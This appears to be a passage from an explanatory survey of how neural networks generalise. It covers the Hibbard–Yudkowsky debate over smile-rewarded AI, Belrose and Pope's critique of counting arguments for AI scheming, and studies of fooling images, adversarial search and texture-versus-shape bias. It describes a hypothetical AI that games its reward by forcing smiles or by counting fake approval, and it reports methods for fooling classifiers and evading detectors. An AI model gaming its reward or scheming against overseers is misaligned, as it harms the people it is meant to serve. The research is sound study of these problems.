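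This answers Hibbard's first reply, but he made a better case in his later emails. In the second, he gave up the idea of permanently fixed recognition and pointed to a design he had published in 2004, in which the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness and is rewarded when people agree with it. In the third, he argued that people broadly agree on how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as they do if its training rewards agreement.

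Continued learning changes the problem, because new labels keep arriving. In the small example above, a single label for a drawn smile would cut the eight remaining rules to four. But this helps only with inputs that people judge before the machine acts on them. Yudkowsky also replied that the machine has to learn what counts as agreement, and that it might count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Greater intelligence would help a machine predict how people would classify something, but whether its reward follows that prediction or some easier substitute depends on how its designers train it.

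Yudkowsky also argues in his essay that even if a powerful machine classified every facial expression exactly as Hibbard would, it could force people's faces into permanent smiles without making them happy. The machine would have learned the intended concept of a smile, and the mistake would be the designers' choice to reward smiles.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) later credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of those warning about machines whose instructions leave out social norms, but still argued that machines should learn human values statistically. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the original objection that a machine that reduced happiness to a number of smileys would hardly be showing intelligence.

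### Why the count is not a probability

The number of rules that fit the labelled images does not show which one a network will learn. Years after Yudkowsky's essay, a reader commented that its huge count of rules is irrelevant because Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about inductive bias. The reader also asked a language model about the tiny smileys, and it answered correctly. This gives some support to Hibbard's expectation that capable systems would not make such a crude mistake, although a correct answer in a conversation doesn't show what an agent would do if a smile detector supplied its reward.

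Belrose and Pope (2024) develop the objection in more detail in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They respond to the claim that AI systems will probably scheme against people because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They show that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work on new data.

One example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible rules for assigning a sum to every pair is $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$, or roughly $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$. Training on 992 problems still leaves about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ rules that fit perfectly. The share of these that get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. If training picked one of the fitting rules at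 random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but in practice such networks do learn to add. Larger networks can compute more rules, most of them bad, but usually do better on new data than smaller ones.

Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can compute rules that fit the training images but fail on new ones. Goldstein and colleagues changed the loss to reward a classifier for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set but had less than 53% accuracy on test data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network gave 98.5% test accuracy. The bad settings of the weights were often close to the good one, but ordinary training did not lead to them.

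Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which shows that "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and you draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random inside the circle.

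The same is true of the rules a network might learn. In a comment under Belrose and Pope's post, one reader argues that simpler rules correspond to more settings of a network's weights. Counting weight settings would then favour simple rules, whereas counting rules treats them all alike. Training doesn't quite match either count, because it follows a path through the weights instead of drawing from a list. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* still accepts that such counts provide some evidence, but less evidence the further they are from how people actually train the systems.

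All of this is consistent with Yudkowsky's central claim. He used the count to show that inductive bias must largely determine how a network generalizes, and the addition network is a good example. Belrose and Pope disagree with him about how well that bias matches what people want. They say that networks almost always learn genuine patterns that carry over to new data, "albeit imperfectly", but they regard it as an open question which learned patterns will have more influence on an AI system outside its training distribution. Their 98.5% figure doesn't answer that question, because it measures accuracy on ordinary test data.

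Even a strong bias towards simple rules can produce the wrong concept. In the table of faces, Rule A depends on one attribute and Rule B on two. A learner that prefers the rule with the fewest attributes will always choose Rule A, even when the designers meant Rule B. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's post makes this point in general terms and describes a case from Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a network to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. But putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, although an astronomical number of useless rules would still have fitted those games.

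### Networks that differ only by chance

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested real networks for this kind of ambiguity. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data that makes a misleading cue useful. For example, if doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, the most accurate rule for those photographs uses the ink, so every network trained on them should fail in much the same way when the ink is missing. With underspecification, identically trained networks can fail in different ways.

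The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The team also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times, varying only the random choices in this last stage.

They then ran two stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test set does not cover. ImageNet-C corrupts the ordinary test images in ways such as pixelation and blur, and they used the strongest level. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

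| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied over 20 times as much. A copy's ordinary score correlated only weakly with its score on corrupted images, and every 95% confidence interval for the correlations included zero. This is partly to be expected, because the ordinary scores hardly differed and so could not predict much.

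Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, while the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4 points. The random seed therefore helps explain the small differences between copies, but not the large drop they share. That drop could come from an inductive bias common to all the copies, or from information that the corruption destroys. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed produces only some of the possible networks that are equally accurate, so the experiment may understate the ambiguity.

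Two copies of a network can also be equally accurate on average but label many individual images differently. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16.0% of the ordinary test images, 24.5% of those in the 113 classes shared with ObjectNet, and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6.4%, 9.4% and 25.3%. Networks that make more mistakes have more opportunities to disagree, so lower accuracy probably accounts for part of the increase.

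Pre-training on far more images made BiT much more accurate, but its copies still varied. On images with changed contrast, they varied more than copies of ResNet-50 did. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as networks grow, underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining room for improvement on unfamiliar images.

They also analysed a simplified network whose first layer has fixed random weights, in the limit where the network and its training set are both very large. Two such networks with different random first layers have practically the same error on the training distribution. Yet a small shift of the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, can roughly triple it while barely affecting the other's. In this model, the shifts that most increase a network's error therefore depend on its random weights.

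The team repeated the experiment with two medical classifiers designed for real use, training each ten times with different random starting weights in the last stage. The first diagnosed diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its copies' AUROC, which measures how well their scores separate diseased from healthy eyes, varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set than on the standard test set. The new camera's set had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but sampling error would not easily explain the difference in variation (p = 0.007).

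The second classifier identified skin conditions, and its copies varied in accuracy between patients with different skin types. For most skin types, small samples could account for the variation. For one type, with 798 images, the variation was larger than expected (p = 0.03). But D'Amour and colleagues examined four types, and the chance of at least one result that extreme among four independent tests is about 11%. They call this analysis exploratory.

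The team also compared the calibration of two copies of the retina classifier. The copies' calibration was nearly the same for all four types of camera in the training set but differed clearly for the new one. A clinic that tested both copies on photographs from its old cameras would have had little reason to prefer either, even though, on photographs from a new camera, the same stated probability could correspond to a different chance of being right for each copy.

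## Experiments with images built to maximise a classifier's confidence

Researchers can study the rule a network has learned by picking a class and searching for an image that the network assigns to it with as much confidence as possible. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran such searches on two networks of the time. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the results, which they called fooling images, looked like static or abstract patterns.

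### How the searches work

The team tested LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet is a small network for MNIST digits, with an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet is a 2012 network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its first answer was wrong for 42.6% of ordinary test photographs.

Most of the fooling images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that improve a score, in this case the network's confidence. The algorithm stores the highest-scoring image so far for each class and repeats three steps.

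1. It picks a stored image at random and changes it at random.
2. It runs the network on the changed image and records the confidence for every class.
3. Wherever that confidence beats the current champion's, the changed image becomes the new champion for that class.

This search needs only the network's outputs, so someone without access to the weights could run it too.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the pixel encoding, an image is a list of pixel values that starts as random noise, and each value changes independently of its neighbours. In the pattern encoding, a small separate network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. Changing one of the network's weights alters the whole picture. The network is built from functions that include sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which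 produce symmetry. The pattern encoding can produce images that both people and classifiers recognise. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used it to breed pictures of recognisable things, and AlexNet's labels for those pictures were often related to the names people gave them.

The third method, gradient ascent, does need the weights. It computes how the confidence $p_k$ in class $k$ would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves all the pixels in the direction that raises it:

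$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \, p_k(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Unlike training, gradient ascent keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The team started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise.

### What the searches produced

For each of the ten digits, the pixel encoding produced images of static within 50 generations that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The pattern encoding reached the same confidence with images that contained more strokes but still did not look like digits. Some shared a feature with the digit they were labelled as. Images labelled "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and images labelled "2" often had a horizontal bar in the lower half.

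The pixel encoding worked less well on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the evolved images was 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although it passed 99% for 45 of them. The pattern encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real test photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly. A confidence threshold low enough to accept most correctly classified photographs would therefore also accept many of these patterns.

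Gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognisable images that an ImageNet classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. Slightly blurring the image at each step, or shrinking its pixel values, made the results look more like the target class but usually lowered the classifier's confidence a little.

The pattern images often show part of an object without the rest of it. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. People who know the label can often see the connection, though Nguyen and colleagues did not expect anyone to guess the label from the image alone. Many images repeat the same part. When the team deleted some of the copies by hand, confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than an object's overall structure, since a network that had learned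 the structure of a fox should become less confident when the fox has many pairs of ears. This is modest evidence because the drops in confidence were small.

High-confidence fooling images were hardest to produce for dogs and cats. ImageNet has many breeds of each, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The network was trained on more pictures of these animals, so it may have learned to recognise them better. Alternatively, the softmax may limit confidence in any one breed, since an image that produces equal logits for two kinds of spaniel cannot get more than 50% for either.

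### Transfer and retraining

If fooling images depended entirely on accidents of one network's weights, other networks would label them differently. The team trained two copies of each network from different random starting weights and gave each copy the pattern images evolved using the other. The ImageNet copies agreed on the label for 64.4% of the images, compared with 0.1% expected from random guessing, but both were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1%. The digit copies agreed on 46.0%, and both were at least 99% confident in the same label for 27.3%.

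Fooling images transferred less well between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Averaging the confidence of three networks did not prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

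Adding fooling images to the training set as a class of their own did not stop new images from fooling digit classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 such images, trained a new network, evolved new images to fool it, added 1,000 of those, and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. By then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but the network's median confidence in newly evolved images was still 99.15%.

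On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The team suspects that generated patterns are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the pattern generator's style, whether or not an image contained a recognisable object. Li and colleagues' "anything else" class had a similar limitation.

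### Searches on later networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and ran them on two newer designs, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a much simpler search. It starts from a black image, sets one colour channel of one random pixel to a random value, and keeps the change only if confidence in the chosen class rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

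| Search | Images tried per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern encoding | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Pattern encoding | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Pixel encoding | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Pixel encoding | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| One pixel at a time | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The first and third rows use the 2014 settings, and their AlexNet figures are close to the original ones. The second pixel row used about six times as many tries and a larger population of images. With those changes, the pixel encoding did as well on AlexNet as the patterns, so its low score in 2014 was mostly due to a short search.

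The simple search changed only about 1% to 4% of the pixels, leaving the picture almost entirely black. It did not work for every class. On AlexNet, confidence stayed low for some classes, which pulled the mean down to 75.4%, well below the median.

Gupta and colleagues also added a fooling class but found that it gave little protection. The simple search, with three times as many tries, still reached median confidences of 97% to nearly 100%. The added class clearly helped only ResNet-50 against the pixel encoding, where median confidence fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict. If the earlier layers give a fooling image much the same features as a real object, a new final layer has little information for telling them apart.

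Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts from a real photograph that the network classifies correctly and moves as far from it as possible without losing the label. For an original image $x$ with label $y$, the search looks for an image $x'$ such that

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \ge \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

where $f$ is the classifier's answer. An ordinary adversarial attack reverses both conditions. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network kept the original label with about 100% confidence even when the change was as large as the image content itself, and in a pilot with five people hardly anyone could still name the object. Transfer depended heavily on the dataset. A second network kept the label for about 97% of the altered digits and 36% of the CIFAR-10 images. For photographs from ten ImageNet classes the figure was 10%, and it fell to zero as the changes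 grew.

A score that measures how far an image's ResNet-18 features lie from those of the training classes flagged every altered CIFAR-10 image. But when Borji added this distance to the quantity that the search minimises, the score flagged none of the images, and nearly all kept their labels. A detector that works on one set of fooling images can therefore fail when the search is designed to evade it.

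Similar searches also affect vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. CLIP, a widely used example, scores how well an image matches a caption. *FoCLIP* (2025) describes a search that raised this score by 27.3% on average while preserving the image's visual quality. Converting the altered images to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for the originals, so their high scores depended heavily on colour. Changes optimised on CLIP can also affect larger systems. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, both since superseded, described an altered photograph of a pizza as chickens. These images are closer to adversarial examples than to fooling images, and they do not show how vision-language models respond to pictures that people cannot recognise.

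### Telling classes apart without describing them

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that a classifier learns what separates the classes from one another, which is less than what makes an image typical of its class. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{\sum_c p(x \mid c)\, p(c)}$$

A classifier estimates the left side. The term $p(x \mid y)$ is how likely the image is among pictures of class $y$. Suppose there are two equally common classes, baseballs and tennis balls, and the input is a sheet of red stitching. Its likelihood is $10^{-40}$ among pictures of baseballs and $10^{-44}$ among pictures of tennis balls. The image is very unlikely in either class, but it is 10,000 times more likely among pictures of baseballs, so the formula gives "baseball" a probability of 99.99%.

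A discriminative model, such as an ordinary classifier, estimates only $p(y \mid x)$. A generative model also represents how images are distributed, so it can compute $p(x)$, the denominator above. A very low $p(x)$ would be a reason to distrust the label. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 did not work well on such large images.

The hypothesis fits the stitching and the grids of buttons, since the search has to add only what distinguishes a class. It explains less about the static, which has no obvious connection with any class. The static may have more to do with cross-entropy leaving the network's answers unconstrained far from the training images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) similarly point out, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, that classifiers learn to tell object classes from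 one another and not necessarily from arbitrary non-objects. They cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which classifiers with a generative component predicted people's judgements better than purely discriminative ones did. Those results support the hypothesis, though only on small images.

### How common such images are

A successful search proves that an image with the desired property exists, but not how often the classifier will receive one. With the 2014 settings, the pattern search tried about two million images to find the 1,000 it kept, and each new image was a modified version of an earlier success. Ordinary photographs are not produced this way. If only one picture in a billion produced a confident but senseless answer, a good search might still find it within an hour, while an ordinary user might never see it.

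Measuring how common such answers are requires images that nobody selected for their effect on the network. Hein and colleagues reported average confidence on images of this kind, showing house numbers and classrooms. The averages were well below 99.99%, but they were high enough to show that high confidence on unfamiliar pictures can occur without searching for images that produce it.

A failed search proves even less. The pixel encoding scored low on AlexNet, but Gupta and colleagues searched longer and found images with nearly 100% confidence.

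Rare images still matter when a person or program is searching for them. Nguyen and colleagues mention a person who shows a pattern to a face-recognition camera, and web pages whose backgrounds mislead an image-based search engine. The same concern applies to the agent in Yudkowsky's argument about smiles. Alignment researchers have a separate dispute about what image a classifier would rate as most face-like.

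### Removing pixels from real photographs

Fooling images contain pixel values that no camera recorded, so the network's confidence in them might come from quirks that never affect its answers on photographs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead started with real photographs and removed as many pixels as possible while keeping the network confident.

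Their method looks for a sufficient input subset, a small set of pixels $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted, $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ masked with the average value, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. The program tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, masks the one that matters least, and repeats until none are left. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. This would take about four billion runs of the network for a large ImageNet photograph, so for those images the team used gradients to estimate which pixels mattered and masked 100 at a time.

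CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels, and networks needed on average 2.2% to 2.5% of them, or about 25 pixels, to be 99% confident. Even with 5% of the pixels, people do only a little better than guessing. Carter and colleagues call a network's confident reliance on such meaningless fragments overinterpretation. On ImageNet, a network called Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to be 90% confident. In one photograph of a pizza, the subset followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it.

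This method also involves a search, looking for a subset that works among more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024. With a random 5% of the pixels instead, the same networks were right only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Even if a subset is sufficient on its own, it may not be what the network used when it had the whole picture.

To test whether the subsets carry real information about the classes, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on these subsets. In every training and test image, they kept only the last remaining pixels (5% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet). They then did the same with randomly chosen pixels. Each figure below is the test accuracy of networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

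| Network and dataset | Whole images | Selected pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals in the benchmark and that a network could use them as a shortcut. If the pixels reflected only the quirks of a single network, new networks would not do so well on unseen test images.

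The selected-pixel column probably overstates how much information the pixels themselves contain. The first network used the whole image to select the pixels, so their positions can contain information about its answer. ResNet20, a smaller network, got 92.5% on whole images but 94.9% when trained and tested on pixels that ResNet18 had selected. Throwing away 95% of an image should not make it easier to classify unless the selection adds information. Random pixels avoid this problem and still allow about 50% accuracy on ten classes and more than 55% on a thousand. But a random tenth of a large photograph is thousands of scattered dots, which may preserve a rough outline of the object. The random-pixel results therefore show that the benchmarks contain redundant information, but not that all of it is meaningless to people.

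The subsets differ from network to network. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy, trained with a different random seed, reached only 25.8% on them. Apparently many small sets of pixels can support a confident answer, and the seed affects which ones a network uses. The locations of the pixels also depend on the method used to find them. On ImageNet they were mostly near the borders of the photographs, which suggests reliance on backgrounds, but the gradient-based version also favoured the borders on CIFAR-10, where the exhaustive version mostly did not.

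Carter and colleagues tried two partial remedies: combining several networks, and randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing. Both increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. Deleting pixels also lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by one percentage point but raised it on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

### Classifiers trained on worst-case changes

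A change to the training itself has a much more visible effect on what these searches produce. Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version of it that the engineers can find nearby. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for the change to an image, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta, y) \right]$$

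For each batch, an inner search takes a few gradient steps to find the small change to each image that raises the loss most. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images.

A simple case shows why an ordinary network is sensitive to tiny changes. Suppose the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights averaging 0.01 in size. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by 4/255, which is barely visible, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the gap by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 23.6, enough to turn near-certainty in one class into near-certainty in the other. Adversarial training penalises rules that add up many weak signals in this way, so a search for high confidence has to make larger changes to the image.

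In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 network adversarially. They then used gradient ascent to maximise its confidence in a chosen class, while keeping the image within a fixed distance of its starting point. This produced recognisable animals and objects of the chosen class. The same procedure turned rough sketches into realistic pictures and horses into zebras. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) notes that, by contrast, the search leads to imperceptible or meaningless changes with an ordinary classifier.

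The starting images probably helped, because Santurkar and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution fitted to real pictures of the class. The search therefore began with suitable colours and a rough layout, whereas Gupta and colleagues started from a black canvas. On the Inception Score, which uses another classifier to measure how varied and easy to label generated images are, Santurkar and colleagues' images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. But they did worse than BigGAN on a measure of how closely the images' statistics match those of real photographs, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. The team explains that its images are in effect adversarial examples, which can also raise the scoring classifier's confidence.

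Maximising a classifier's confidence can produce a recognisable image even if the classifier is inaccurate or has not learned the intended concept. The network used to make these pictures classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, far below an ordinary ResNet-50. One adversarially trained classifier for horses and zebras relied on the background, and maximising its confidence changed the scenery instead of the animal.

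Other searches still expose failures in adversarially trained networks. Carter and colleagues found that one such CIFAR-10 network remained confident on tiny, meaningless subsets of pixels. Borji's search on another adversarially trained network kept the original label in every trial, but an image that keeps its label may still be recognisable. Santurkar and colleagues' results suggest that images made from such networks may retain more of the object.

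Reznik and colleagues tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on images that do look like objects. They searched an image generator's inputs for ones that produced pictures two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to target it, while the majority choice of other viewers predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The average over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches each human choice. The scores are therefore informative only about differences between the classifiers, and none of the four did clearly better than the others.

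Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer measure because they were not used in the search. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. As Reznik and colleagues point out, adversarial training constrains a network's answers only in a small neighbourhood around each training image. It does not directly specify where the boundaries between classes should lie beyond that neighbourhood. Among the seventeen, those that withstood attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often.

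## Experiments that separate the cues a classifier could have learned

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline, the fur and often the sofa all indicate the same label. A classifier that answers "cat" could be using any of them, and testing it on similar photographs doesn't show which. Researchers therefore make pictures in which the cues no longer all indicate the same label.

Researchers can train a network on labeled pictures in which two cues always agree, then test it on pictures in which the cues disagree, to see which cue it learned when either would have worked. They can also show an already trained network a picture with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, to see which cue determines its answer, though such a conflict might never occur in normal use. Or they can remove one cue and measure how far accuracy falls, which shows how much the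 network depended on it. The last two tests can lead to different conclusions about the same network, because it may follow texture when cues conflict and still do well when texture is removed.

### Texture against shape

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s, slide small filters across the picture. Many researchers assumed that these networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether CNNs mostly use texture instead.

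The team used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The objects belonged to 16 everyday categories, such as cat, clock and truck. All four networks in the test had classified the source pictures correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise that limited further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The team told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The table includes only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

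| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

For an image of a tabby cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% and split nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks, and on those the answer often matched neither object.

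The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But line drawings are unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, and this covariate shift could have lowered accuracy even if texture didn't matter. Geirhos and colleagues designed the conflict images to avoid that problem.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether different training images could change a classifier's preference for texture over shape. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class but the shapes mostly survived. On test images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The same network design can therefore favour either cue, depending on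 its training images.

Training on ordinary ImageNet does little to make a network learn overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a variant of ResNet-50 that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. The correct label was still among its five most probable answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full network. When they trained and tested both networks on repainted pictures, the patch network scored 10.0% and the full network 79.0%. The full network also transferred better from repainted pictures to ordinary ones, scoring 82.6%, than from ordinary pictures to repainted ones, where it scored 16.4%.

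The network trained on repainted pictures was more robust to almost every distortion the team tried, apart from blurring. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to its use of shape, but later work makes that explanation less certain. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite evidence from one study that repainting may improve robustness regardless of shape bias, and from another that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

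### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also dispute the conclusion about texture. They argue that the supposed textures contained colour and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spread them over the background as well as the object, so the texture class took up more of the picture. Both problems would push networks towards the texture answer. They also object that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged unsure viewers towards shape.

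In their own experiment, they removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original pictures.

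| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

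Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that used only texture should have lost little accuracy. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of it. This is good evidence that the network needed more than texture, although shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet.

The figures are weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture, because the treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured about 52% of the texture remaining after the smoothing filter, but about 18% of the shape remaining after shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid. A filter that left only about 18% of the texture might have done more damage. They acknowledge that their filter reduces texture without eliminating it and that no treatment isolates one cue perfectly.

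The dispute is partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of one of those bottles local shape. A network that recognises small parts without using their arrangement fits both accounts, but not the view that CNNs assemble parts into whole objects.

Newer networks come closer to people on both kinds of test. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision transformers have a weaker texture bias, and models trained on pictures together with text use shape more as people do. In their own results, CLIP nearly matches people when local shape is disrupted. The two ResNet-50 rows show that training can produce much of this difference without a change in the network's design. But modern training often includes pictures with pieces blanked out, and Burgert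 and colleagues warn that this may prepare a network specifically for shuffled pictures.

The cues a classifier relies on also depend on the kind of images it classifies. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical and aerial images and repeated the cue-removal tests. Medical classifiers mostly depended on colour, except on chest X-rays, which are grey. Smoothing lowered performance much more for classifiers of aerial images than for classifiers of everyday objects. Fields and residential areas often differ in surface pattern, so designers may intend texture to be part of what those labels mean, in which case relying on it is not a shortcut.

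### Digits stacked on photographs

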